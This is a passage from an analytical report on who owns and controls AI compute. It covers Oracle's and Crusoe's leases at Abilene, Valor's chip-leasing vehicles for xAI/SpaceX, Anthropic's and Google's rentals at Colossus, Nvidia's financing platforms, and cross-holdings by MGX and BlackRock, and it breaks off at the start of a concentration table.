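Crusoe could offer the land to Meta and then to Microsoft because Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had reached only preliminary agreements, and nobody had signed a binding lease for it. Oracle had already leased all eight original buildings, so Crusoe could not offer those to anyone else and continued to build them for Oracle and OpenAI. The episode is good evidence that a developer can redirect planned capacity, but not that it can take working capacity away from a tenant.

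Even with planned capacity, Crusoe seems to have had less choice than the word "redirect" implies, because OpenAI and Oracle each turned down the expansion before Crusoe gave it to someone else. A developer would have more power if it could choose between two tenants that wanted the same site, as may have happened with Meta and Microsoft.

The expansion has fewer companies between owner and user than the neighboring campus. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) lists Microsoft as the owner of the chips and their likely user, and projects 672 megawatts of IT capacity and a cost of $25.5 billion by the end of 2027. It also says Microsoft acquired the site, whereas O'Brien describes Crusoe as the builder and does not say who will own the buildings. A lease seems more likely than a purchase, since Crusoe was offering Meta a lease a few weeks earlier. Either way, Oracle is not involved,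 and two AI developers will train models on the same tract under different arrangements.

### What Oracle can do that a landlord cannot

Crusoe operates the Abilene buildings, so it could shut off the cooling or the power to a whole hall. Oracle can act much more selectively because it runs the cloud. According to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company provisions, manages, upgrades and maintains its cloud service for its customers. In practice, it can probably do all of the following without touching the building:

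- **Admit a user.** Oracle creates the accounts and assigns machines to them. If part of a campus were free, it could give that part to another AI company.
- **Limit a user.** It could assign fewer machines, restrict network connections or put off replacing failed hardware.
- **Suspend a user.** It could disable OpenAI's accounts while the machines stayed on and ready for someone else.

Oracle also decides where new hardware goes first. It delivered 850 megawatts of capacity in the three months to August 2026, and more than 300,000 chips to its AI customers over roughly the same period, according to Oracle (2026). When chips are scarce, sending the next shipment to one customer makes another wait. A few weeks' delay could look like an ordinary supply problem, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if Oracle favored one customer.

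None of these powers amounts to workload control, and Oracle may know little about what OpenAI is training. An operator can see how much power and network traffic a cluster uses, which is often enough to tell that a large job is running. If OpenAI has the machines to itself and encrypts its data, Oracle would find it much harder to learn what the model can do.

The contract between Oracle and OpenAI is not public, so its limits on Oracle can only be inferred. Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer for unpaid bills, security threats or illegal use, often after a warning and some time to fix the problem. A customer spending more than $300 billion could almost certainly negotiate narrower grounds for suspension and longer notice. It would also want a promise of specific capacity by specific dates, and compensation if machines were unavailable. Oracle warns investors that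 missing its "service level commitments" could hurt its business, so it does make such promises to customers.

Oracle has at least as strong a financial reason not to suspend OpenAI, because it would lose the revenue and still owe rent on the data centers it leases. Oracle's contracted future revenue was $664 billion at the end of August 2026. If most of the $300 billion agreement was still in that total, OpenAI accounted for close to half of it. According to a filing quoted by TechRadar, Oracle had also committed by November 2025 to $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity and lasting 15 to 19 years.

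A government order could override both restraints. Oracle lists possible government restrictions on computing resources, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customer access among its business risks. If a US agency lawfully ordered Oracle to cut off a customer, Oracle would have a defense against a breach-of-contract claim and the technical means to comply within hours. Giving the same order to Blue Owl's funds would achieve little, because they would have to work through Crusoe and could not separate one user's jobs from another's.

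### Who chooses the next user

Oracle is responsible for finding another user for these campuses if OpenAI leaves, for as long as Oracle's leases last, whereas at Hyperion that responsibility lies with Blue Owl's side if Meta leaves. If OpenAI's contract ended, Oracle would still be the tenant and could offer the machines to any other AI company through its cloud without asking the owner to approve a new lease. Oracle's Michigan leases, presumably the ones at Saline, support this by giving it a broad right to sublet.

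Oracle will probably need that freedom. According to its annual report, its data-center leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price. If it rented a campus for 15 years at $1 billion a year and sold the capacity to OpenAI for five, it would still owe $10 billion in rent when OpenAI's contract ended, with no customer committed to covering it. Oracle warns that it might be unable to re-lease, repurpose or assign such space on acceptable terms. After five years, the original chips would also be near the end of their useful life, so a new customer might expect Oracle to buy another set.

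OpenAI could lose a campus even if it paid every bill, because the owner could end Oracle's lease if Oracle stopped paying rent. Oracle, by contrast, could keep its leases if OpenAI stopped paying, and eventually give the machines to someone else. A customer in OpenAI's position often asks the landlord for a direct agreement, which would let it take over the lease if the tenant fails. Neither OpenAI nor the owners of the three campuses have announced one. Even with such an agreement, OpenAI might get only the buildings, because the chips would belong to Oracle or be held by its creditors.

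## Vehicles that own the chips

Oracle rents buildings and mostly buys its own chips. xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX bought in February 2026, has done nearly the reverse at Colossus, its data-center complex in Memphis, Tennessee. It preferred to own its data centers but couldn't afford all the chips, so it rents many of the chips from vehicles arranged by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners.

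### Why chips and buildings need different vehicles

Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, and by then Meta may have replaced the chips in the buildings several times. Lenders who take chips as collateral want to be repaid while the chips are still worth something. When Valor sought up to $12 billion of debt in 2025 to buy chips for xAI, some lenders pushed for repayment within three years, according to The Paypers.

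The owner of unused chips can also truck them to another site, whereas the owner of an empty data center has to find a tenant who wants that location. Not every data center can take the newest racks, though, because they need liquid cooling and a lot of power. An AI developer also has a strong reason to keep paying for chips when money is short, because it can't train models without them.

### What Valor set up for xAI

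The original plan was for one large vehicle. *Musk's xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025), citing The Information, describes an SPV with $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt that would buy Nvidia chips for the Colossus 2 site. Nvidia would contribute up to $2 billion, probably as part of the $7.5 billion, although International Business Times UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* lists it separately, which would bring the total to $22 billion. xAI was to lease the chips for five years, according to Verdict, and could buy them at the end.

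Valor then raised the money in stages. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure L.P., which was buying $5.4 billion of equipment to lease to an xAI subsidiary, according to tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. If the $3.5 billion was all debt, equity covered the other $1.9 billion. That is 35% of the total, close to the share in the original plan.

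Nvidia invested as a limited partner, a role that normally brings a share of the profits but little say in management. Apollo did not disclose the size of Nvidia's stake. MEXC's *Nvidia Valor GPU deal under fire* puts it at $1.9 billion, which would be all of the equity, but Apollo said in its announcement that other institutions also invested. The MEXC article quotes the investor Michael Burry, who called the deal "round-tripped capital" because Nvidia's investment helps pay for its own chips. That is true of Nvidia's share, but about two-thirds of the money came through Apollo's financing.

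SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before its initial public offering in June, shows that a subsidiary called CTC has signed three leases with Valor:

| Lease signed | Total payments | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $6.99 billion | about $5.3 billion (implied) |
| January 2026 | $6.63 billion | $5.37 billion |
| April 2026 | $6.59 billion | about $5.2 billion (estimated) |

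The first amount raised comes from the debt still owed at the end of 2025, plus the payments CTC had made, minus interest. The third assumes a similar ratio of payments to money raised. Apollo's $5.4 billion deal could be either of the first two. The payments add up to $20.2 billion, but the original $20 billion plan was for the amount to be raised, and Valor has raised only about $16 billion.

### Who owns the chips now, and in 2031

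In a sale-leaseback, a company sells something it owns and rents it back from the buyer. In its accounts, SpaceX describes the Valor deals as "failed" sale-leasebacks. Under US accounting rules, the sale doesn't count if the lease leaves the seller with most of the benefit of the asset. SpaceX therefore keeps the chips on its balance sheet and reports Valor's money as debt, which stood at $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026.

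Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to treat the deals as ordinary leases. The filing says only that the deals were "deemed" failed sale-leasebacks and doesn't mention a disagreement, so the refusal is Roytburg's inference.

Valor's vehicles probably have legal title to the chips during the leases, though the accounting does not establish this. Who owns the chips afterward depends on the purchase option. SpaceX's note on its dealings with Valor does not mention one, so the signed leases may differ from the plan. If SpaceX can buy the chips for a token sum, US commercial law would probably treat the arrangement as a secured loan from the start, and Valor would have a lender's claim instead of ownership. If SpaceX has no option or must pay the market price, Valor could be left with five-year-old chips to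 sell or rent out when the last lease ends in 2031.

The same filing describes an older deal, from 2024, in which a company that is now part of SpaceX sold servers and network equipment to a municipality and leased them back to reduce its property tax. The municipality paid by issuing $700 million of bonds to the company. The rent and the bond payments cancel out, so the municipality owns the equipment on paper but has almost no financial stake in it. Valor's investors, by contrast, have put in real money and depend on SpaceX's rent.

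SpaceX also rents power equipment for its data-center campus from Stateline Power, a joint venture in which it owns 49.9% and the energy company Solaris owns 50.1%. SpaceX leaves Stateline off its balance sheet, partly because it can't control where the equipment goes after the first rental term. Meta gives a similar reason for not consolidating Hyperion.

### What changed when SpaceX bought xAI

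The merger gave Valor a stronger company to rely on. X.AI Corp., part of xAI, had guaranteed some of CTC's obligations under the first lease. By June 2026, SpaceX "or one of its subsidiaries" guaranteed the payments on all three leases. Roytburg describes SpaceX itself as the guarantor, but the wording also allows for a subsidiary.

xAI's credit had been weak. It was paying 12.5% interest on $3 billion of bonds, which SpaceX repaid in March 2026 with part of a cheaper $20 billion loan. SpaceX still signed the third Valor lease in April, so it evidently found the leases useful even when it could borrow in its own name. One likely reason is that the $20 billion loan falls due within two years, while the third lease spreads payments over five.

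The merger also put Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, on both sides of the leases, because he has been a SpaceX director since 2010. Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert, told Roytburg that SpaceX describes its terms with Tesla as no worse than an unrelated party would offer but makes no such statement about Valor. This doesn't prove that the rent is too high, but it makes Valor seem less likely to enforce the leases strictly if SpaceX missed a payment. Elon Musk had 85% of SpaceX's votes before the offering and can remove Gracias from the board, though Valor's lenders would have less reason to be patient with SpaceX.

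### Anthropic and Google at Colossus

According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, and weeks later agreed to provide Google with about 110,000 for $920 million a month. Google pays more than twice as much per chip, probably because it gets newer ones.

The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic took all of the older Colossus 1 site, mainly to serve users of its Claude models, and that Musk was preparing Colossus 2 for training. But an earlier version of SpaceX's filing, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes Anthropic as having capacity at both sites while SpaceX trains its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has a little over 220,000 chips, so roughly 100,000 of Anthropic's chips are probably at Colossus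 2.

Some of those chips could be Valor's. If so, a Valor vehicle owns them, SpaceX runs them and Anthropic decides which models to train or serve on them. This arrangement is plausible but unconfirmed, because SpaceX has not published which customers use the leased equipment.

SpaceX has more power over Anthropic's access than Blue Owl has over Meta's at Hyperion. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. According to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX's Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026), Musk said that this applies after an initial 180 days and that SpaceX wanted a short commitment so it could take the capacity back. SpaceX, a competitor, can therefore remove Anthropic from the machines even if Anthropic hasn't defaulted. Anthropic would keep its models under the contract but would have to find somewhere else to run them.

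SpaceX would lose a lot of money by doing so. Its payments to Valor average about $4 billion a year, an amount Anthropic pays SpaceX in just over three months. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November, SpaceX was making more than half its revenue from renting computing power to those two companies. But that income is not secure. The cloud contracts SpaceX signed in the second quarter accounted for $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), while Anthropic alone would pay close to $45 billion if it stayed until May 2029. The right to leave early probably explains most of the difference.

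### How much rent the chips have to earn

Suppose an invented vehicle, Juniper Compute, buys 400,000 chips and their network for $20 billion and leases them to an AI lab for five years. Its investors and lenders together want a return of 10% a year, and they expect to sell the chips for $4 billion at the end. The lab pays at the end of each year.

1. At 10% a year, $4 billion in five years is worth 4 / 1.1⁵ = $2.48 billion today.
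2. The rent has to cover the other $17.52 billion.
3. One dollar a year for five years is worth $3.79 today, so the rent is 17.52 / 3.79 = $4.62 billion a year.

The rent depends heavily on the expected resale value:

| Expected resale value | Annual rent |
|---|---|
| nothing | $5.28 billion |
| $4 billion | $4.62 billion |
| $8 billion | $3.97 billion |

If Juniper charges $4.62 billion and the chips turn out to be worthless, its return falls from 10% to about 5%. Valor seems to have avoided most of this risk. SpaceX's payments exceed the money raised by about 31% on the first lease and 24% on the second, so Valor's vehicles can recover their money and earn a return even if they never sell a chip. Their main risk is that SpaceX stops paying.

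The lab owes Juniper the same rent whether or not it uses the chips. The rent comes to $1.32 per chip per hour, so if the chips are in use only half the time, each hour of use costs $2.64. A month with the chips idle costs the lab $385 million. Juniper still benefits when they are fully used, because a lab that earns nothing from them may eventually default. Engineers also face pressure to keep chips in use. Udinmwen reports that Musk warned SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" (AI chips) was a firing offense.

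The calculation doesn't depend on which model the lab trains. Juniper would care if a model led to a lawsuit or government order that stopped the lab from paying, or if the lab put the chips at risk by breaking export rules. Otherwise, revenue from a dangerous model that sells well covers the rent as reliably as revenue from a safe one. If the lab paused a training run to test for dangerous abilities, it could use the chips to answer customers' questions in the meantime, so the pause wouldn't have to cost the full $385 million a month. But if the lab had no other profitable work for the chips, the rent would give it a reason to resume quickly.

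Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* likewise treats SpaceX's computing power as an asset whose value doesn't depend on the models that run on it. Anthropic's contract is good evidence for this view, because Anthropic pays for the machines even though it competes with Grok.

### Nvidia's plan to raise $500 billion

In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it would set up independent financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing equipment. Computing power would serve as collateral for new debt, according to Gillespie (2026). The plan could make vehicles like Valor's a standard product, available to companies without a longtime backer such as Gracias.

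The $500 billion figure is a target. *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the agreements are non-binding, and IT Brief UK notes that the sum is neither a single fund nor a commitment to one customer. Each platform could still end up owning chips or lending to customers who own them.

One motive for the new plan is to reduce Nvidia's risk. Nvidia had been supporting customers directly, including by guaranteeing OpenAI's Ohio leases. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) interprets the plan as a sign that Nvidia will finance only so much alone. Roytburg (2026) describes it as a way for customers to buy chips while Nvidia limits its exposure.

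Two features could change how chip owners behave. In a separate article, Nvidia promises a "diverse customer base". A platform that rents to many developers can move capacity from a failed customer to a healthy one, whereas a vehicle with one tenant has to find a new one. The announcement also includes a promise of "usage-linked revenue". If that means rent that rises with use, the owners would lose money directly when chips sat idle, so they would have a reason to monitor how busy the machines were, but still little reason to ask what they were computing.

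The plan also relies on chips keeping their value. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) points out that older Nvidia chips have held up as collateral, but that a much more efficient way to build AI could reduce demand for them. Six platforms would then try to sell similar chips at the same time. The law firm BCLP advises lenders to ask what will still be valuable once the first generation of hardware has been replaced. A vehicle that owns only chips may have very little of value left at that point.

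### What a chip owner can do that a landlord cannot

If a tenant defaults, a chip owner can take back the equipment and lease it to someone else. Blue Owl's funds could at most force Meta to move its computers out of the building, and Meta could install them elsewhere. If Valor's vehicles took back their chips, SpaceX would still have the building and the power but would need new hardware before it could train models there.

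The law also gives equipment owners faster remedies than it gives landlords, who often need a court order to evict a tenant. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have largely adopted as their commercial law, the owner of leased equipment can generally repossess it after a default without going to court, if it does so peacefully. It can also disable business equipment on site. A lender with a claim on the chips has similar rights, so Valor would have these powers even if a court treated its leases as loans. If the lessee or tenant files for bankruptcy, however, equipment owners and landlords normally both have to stop and wait.

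To repossess the chips, Valor would need to get into a guarded building that SpaceX controls. SpaceX's filing mentions "access agreements" with Valor but does not describe them. They may give Valor or its lenders a right to enter and remove the equipment. Moving 100,000 chips would take weeks and could damage some of them, so a creditor would probably prefer to leave them in place and bring in a new user. That would require SpaceX's cooperation or a court order.

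A chip owner can also set conditions before it hands over the chips. Equipment leases commonly limit where the lessee may take the equipment and whether it may sublet it, so Valor could have asked for a veto over customers such as Anthropic. SpaceX's published descriptions of the leases don't mention such a veto. A lease could also ban certain kinds of training, but checking compliance would be about as hard for a chip owner as for a landlord. As long as SpaceX keeps paying, Valor probably has no right to stop a training run.

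## Investors that hold stakes in several campuses and labs

Valor's vehicles have little say over what SpaceX computes, and Blue Owl's funds have little say over what Meta will compute at Hyperion. But some investors hold stakes in many campuses and labs. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that was to fund part of the original Stargate venture, owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, as well as part of a company with 51 data-center campuses. If each stake gives MGX a little influence, its combined influence might be large.

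Investors have won valuable rights in individual deals, but there doesn't seem to be a publicly documented case of an investor using its position at one company to change a decision at another.

### What five investors hold

The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In early 2026 MGX joined xAI's $20 billion funding round and co-led rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI. It bought more of Anthropic in May and at the company's IPO in November. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX's Anthropic stake had gained about $20 billion by November 19.

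BlackRock has very different rights in its two largest known campus positions. At Hyperion it bought about 11% of the bond issue, a holding that *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new* (Goldman, 2025) puts at more than $3 billion. A bondholder can do little unless the borrower breaks the terms of the bonds. At El Paso, BlackRock's funds own 80% of the venture and would probably choose the next tenant if Meta left. BlackRock is mostly managing other people's money in both cases.

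Nvidia has the widest range of roles. It invested in the Valor vehicle that buys chips for xAI, guaranteed leases for OpenAI and committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic, while selling chips to nearly everyone in the industry.

| Investor | Date | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | February, May and November 2026 | Anthropic | Shareholder |
| MGX | 2025 and March 2026 | OpenAI | Shareholder |
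| MGX | January 2026 | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Shareholder |
| MGX | July 2026 | Aligned Data Centers | Part-owner of a landlord |
| BlackRock | October 2025 | Hyperion bonds | Lender |
| BlackRock | July 2026 | 80% of the El Paso venture, through funds | Landlord to Meta |
| BlackRock | July 2026 | Aligned Data Centers, through funds | Part-owner of a landlord |
| Blue Owl | October 2024 and May 2025 | Abilene venture, through funds | Landlord to Oracle |
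| Blue Owl | October 2025 | 80% of the Hyperion venture, through funds | Landlord to Meta |
| SoftBank | By November 2025 | OpenAI | Shareholder |
| SoftBank | January and August 2026 | SB Energy's campuses in Texas and Ohio | Landlord to OpenAI |
| Nvidia | November 2025 | Anthropic | Shareholder and supplier |
| Nvidia | August 2026 | OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Guarantor and supplier |

Adding up these stakes can exaggerate their importance. In May 2026, MGX expected its portfolio companies to have contracts for more than 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). MGX owns shares in these companies but cannot direct the capacity they contract.

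### The AI Infrastructure Partnership and Aligned

Several of these investors are partners in one fund, the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP). BlackRock, MGX, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which BlackRock owns, announced it in September 2024 under a slightly different name. BlackRock runs the fund through GIP, according to Data Center Dynamics. GIP also took part in the El Paso deal on BlackRock's side.

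Nvidia started as technical adviser to the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP) and became a member of the fund in 2025, when xAI also joined. BlackRock (2025) then announced the Kuwait Investment Authority as the first outside financial investor to anchor the fund. The Singaporean state investor Temasek followed, and the fund accepted its first round of commitments in October 2025, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), the law firm that advised Temasek. AIP wants to raise $30 billion of equity, which could support $100 billion of investment once it adds debt.

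Two of the members, Microsoft and xAI, compete to sell AI services, and a third, Nvidia, supplies them both. MGX and Temasek, also members, own shares in Anthropic, which competes with Microsoft and xAI.

AIP's first investment was Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company that builds and operates data centers. In October 2025 AIP, MGX and GIP agreed to buy all of its equity from funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management and their co-investors, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025). The deal closed on July 21, 2026. It gave Aligned an enterprise value of about $40 billion, which includes debt, so the buyers probably paid the sellers much less.

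MGX and GIP took part both as members of AIP and as separate buyers. The announcement by Aligned Data Centers (2026) omits the three buyers' shares and the board's membership. Aligned's chief executive, Andrew Schaap, and his managers are staying, and the buyers promised the company "operational independence". But the owners of a whole company can normally replace its managers, so this independence will probably last only as long as the buyers want it to.

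The announcement names no tenants either. CNA's *BlackRock-backed group commits $5 billion for Aligned Data Centers after completing acquisition* describes the customers as hyperscalers and cloud companies. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, so it could be both a tenant and a part-owner, though neither source confirms this.

Aligned has 51 campuses with more than 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity, or about 125 megawatts per campus. The El Paso campus alone should have 960 megawatts. A typical Aligned campus is therefore too small to compete with the largest training campuses, though some may be much larger than average, and smaller ones can still run models for users.

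The buyers committed another $5 billion for expansion. At Cleary Gottlieb's prices, that would pay for roughly 360 to 625 megawatts of empty shell, or five times as much if lenders supplied 80% of the money. The members' influence over who gets computing power would be greatest in this expansion, because Aligned hasn't built the buildings yet and no one occupies them. When BlackRock and its partners launched the fund, they promised "full access on a non-exclusive basis" for many companies. Because this is a public promise rather than a published contract, an AI lab that Aligned turned away probably couldn't enforce it.

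### Stargate UAE

MGX has associates on both the building and operating sides of Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt data-center cluster near Abu Dhabi. The cluster is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers on about 26 square kilometers. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in 2025, they planned for G42 to build it and for OpenAI and Oracle to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

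Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is doing the construction. Its chief commercial officer, Greg Jasmin, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity to customers in 2026. G42 is building for OpenAI, and MGX, which G42 co-founded, owns part of OpenAI. Peng Xiao, who heads G42, attended MGX's February board meeting, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026). SoftBank similarly owns both OpenAI shares and the company that is OpenAI's landlord in Ohio.

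The UAE's influence over Stargate UAE comes mostly from hosting the site. State-backed companies plan much of the country's power supply, and at full load the site would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers do today.

Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026. By September the UAE was reworking the 5-gigawatt plan into a network of smaller sites with air defenses and some underground facilities, according to a Reuters report cited in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Large training runs work best when chips are close together, so the redesign could limit what OpenAI or anyone else can do in the later phases. The UAE could have made the same decision even if MGX had never bought a share in OpenAI.

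### Votes, vetoes and information

Owning part of a lab gives an investor little voting power. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders can therefore outvote MGX, Nvidia and every other ordinary shareholder combined on those matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the newsletter thezvi, adds that Google and Amazon receive shares with no votes. Google's stake is nonetheless large, and Fortune (2026) valued it at about $135 billion in June. Before SpaceX's IPO, Musk's voting majority similarly allowed him to outvote all its other shareholders.

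An investor with few votes could still have a board seat. The accounts of MGX's 2026 board meetings cover its investments in all three labs but mention no MGX seats on the labs' boards. The best-documented personal overlap is at SpaceX, where Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a director. No public evidence shows that he used the seat to change how SpaceX uses Valor's chips.

Each known consent right covers one project. Nvidia's rights over chips and leases in Ohio, for example, apply only there. No published term gives Nvidia a veto at Anthropic because of its guarantees for OpenAI, or gives BlackRock's funds a veto at El Paso because BlackRock lent money to Hyperion's owner.

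An investor in several campuses can probably use information from one deal in another more easily than it can use its votes. Buyers of privately sold bonds normally receive documents that explain how the borrower will repay them. BlackRock would have seen such documents for Hyperion before its funds joined the nearly identical venture at El Paso. That could have helped it negotiate, unless internal rules kept its bond managers from sharing what they knew.

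An investor in two rival labs could also learn about both labs' plans. Musk argued in a lawsuit that OpenAI had kept its investors from also backing xAI, but Altman denied this in a 2025 declaration (Foretek, 2025, *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'*). MGX later invested in both companies. OpenAI could still limit the confidential information it shares with investors who are allowed to back a rival.

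MGX's board discussed revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic in October, before Anthropic's IPO, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). Any large shareholder might receive this kind of financial information, so the discussion is not evidence that MGX learns what the labs are training.

Aligned could be a more useful source of information because a landlord learns how much power a tenant wants and when, which can reveal a lab's expansion plans months in advance. AIP's members would have an advantage if Aligned passed this on to them. The buyers have not published any terms that entitle them to this information or prohibit sharing it.

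### Refusing new money

An investor can pressure a company by declining to fund it again. Blue Owl's withdrawal from the Saline Township campus is the clearest example of a refusal, but there is no sign that Blue Owl was seeking a concession elsewhere.

MGX would find it hard to pressure the leading labs this way. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX plans to invest around $10 billion a year and that AI companies had raised $416.6 billion so far in 2026. MGX's annual budget is about 2.4% of that. Anthropic had $131 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could have done without MGX's next investment. It initially turned down Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, but later changed its mind.

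Campuses are more exposed than labs, because few investors can provide tens of billions of dollars for one project. A large lender may matter more to a campus than any of the shareholders in the table. PIMCO was the main lender at both Hyperion and Saline. If it declined to fund a third campus, the developer might have to accept a higher interest rate or a long delay.

### Allocating chips and capacity

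Nvidia has the most obvious way to favor one lab, since it can decide whose chip order to fill first. At Abilene, it helped bring Meta into talks over the expansion site, but the site went to Microsoft. Neither this episode nor the Ohio guarantee shows that Nvidia sends chips to a lab because it owns shares in that lab.

Anthropic is good evidence that investors' stakes don't strongly affect which suppliers a lab chooses. Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in it in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Yet Anthropic later signed with competing suppliers for 5 gigawatts of capacity using Google's chips and up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon. Anthropic had also annoyed Nvidia and Microsoft in 2025 by defending strict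 limits on chip exports, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026), but both invested anyway.

Suppliers may still offer better service to companies they invest in. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix invested in Anthropic in May 2026 as "strategic infrastructure partners". Anthropic expected these relationships to help it expand reliably, according to the funding announcement on the website of GIC, another Singaporean state investor. That statement is weaker than a promise to fill Anthropic's orders first, because investors usually hope for a return and companies usually hope for a dependable supplier.

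MGX, the French state bank Bpifrance and the AI developer Mistral plan to develop up to 3 gigawatts of data-center capacity in France through a company called Campus AI, and Mistral will get priority access, Varghese reports. Because this right belongs to Mistral, it probably reduces MGX's freedom to give the space to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### How overlapping stakes change an investor's interests

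Investors may behave differently when they own shares in competitors, even if they never tell the companies what to do. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing power. A fund that owns 2% of each company bears $300 million of the cost and has a claim on $300 million of the revenue. Before tax and SpaceX's expenses, these amounts cancel out, so the fund has little reason to care about the price. A fund with 3% of SpaceX and 1% of Anthropic has a claim on $450 million of the revenue and bears $150 million of the cost, so it would prefer a high price. MGX owns shares in both companies but has not published its percentages, so outsiders can't tell which company it would favor.

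The same reasoning applies to a race between labs. An investor that owns equal shares of three labs gains little when one takes customers from another, and might prefer that they compete less. But MGX also owns part of Aligned, which earns more when all the labs rent more space. MGX therefore probably benefits most when the industry spends more on computing power, rather than when one lab wins or everyone slows down. The voting rights and contracts known so far give it little power to influence that spending.

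### Are the funds passive?

A fund manager might object that these investors are passive, owe duties to their own investors and compete with one another. MGX does appear passive in its stakes in labs, based on what is public, but not in Aligned, where it and the other buyers own the whole company and can presumably set its budget and strategy.

Duties to investors are a real restraint when two funds have different investors. If MGX persuaded Aligned to rent a building to OpenAI for $50 million a year below the market price, MGX might recover its share of the loss through its OpenAI stake, but investors in AIP with no OpenAI shares would lose money and have good reason to object. The restraint is weaker within a single fund, such as MGX's own $49 billion fund, where outside institutions might be happy to lose a little on one holding to gain more on another. MGX's chairman is also a senior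 security official, so the UAE could have aims for its investments besides profit, though there is no public evidence that he has used MGX to influence a lab's models.

Investors compete for some deals and share others. Blackstone took Blue Owl's place at Saline, which limited the damage from Blue Owl's departure. But BlackRock lent to the company through which Blue Owl's funds own the Hyperion campus, and it invests alongside MGX and Microsoft in AIP. A lab that falls out with one investor may therefore find that the next is the first one's partner.

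The best evidence against the passive view would be a contract term that links a right at one company to a decision at another. Such a term could take several forms:

- A fund can withhold construction money for a campus unless the lab that will use it sells shares to the fund.
- A missed payment at one campus lets an investor act against the same tenant at another campus, even if the tenant has paid its rent there.
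- AIP's members can block Aligned from renting to competitors of the labs they own.

Mistral's priority access and Nvidia's exclusivity in Ohio are the closest published terms, but each applies within one project. The unpublished agreements for AIP, Aligned or the labs' funding rounds could contain stronger terms. OpenAI was preparing for a possible IPO in October, and US companies that go public usually have to file their most important contracts, so its prospectus could reveal whether its large investors have rights of this kind.

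## How ownership vehicles affect measured concentration and legal duties

Blue Owl's funds are among the largest owners of AI campuses, but they would be missing from a list of companies that own AI chips or train models. Measured concentration of computing power therefore depends on whether the measure counts site owners, chip owners or model developers. Legal duties also depend on a company's role, because most rules on advanced AI apply to the companies that develop models and few apply to site owners.

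### The same campuses counted by owner and by user

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares of everyone in a market:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

Each s is one party's share in percent. A single owner scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal owners score 10 × 10² = 1,000.

The table below gives each campus's IT capacity. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the four largest operating campuses listed, and the figure for the fifth comes from its *Colossus 1*. The planned figures come from its entries for individual sites, including *Meta Hyperion*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*.

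| Campus | Status | IT capacity (MW) | Majority owner | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
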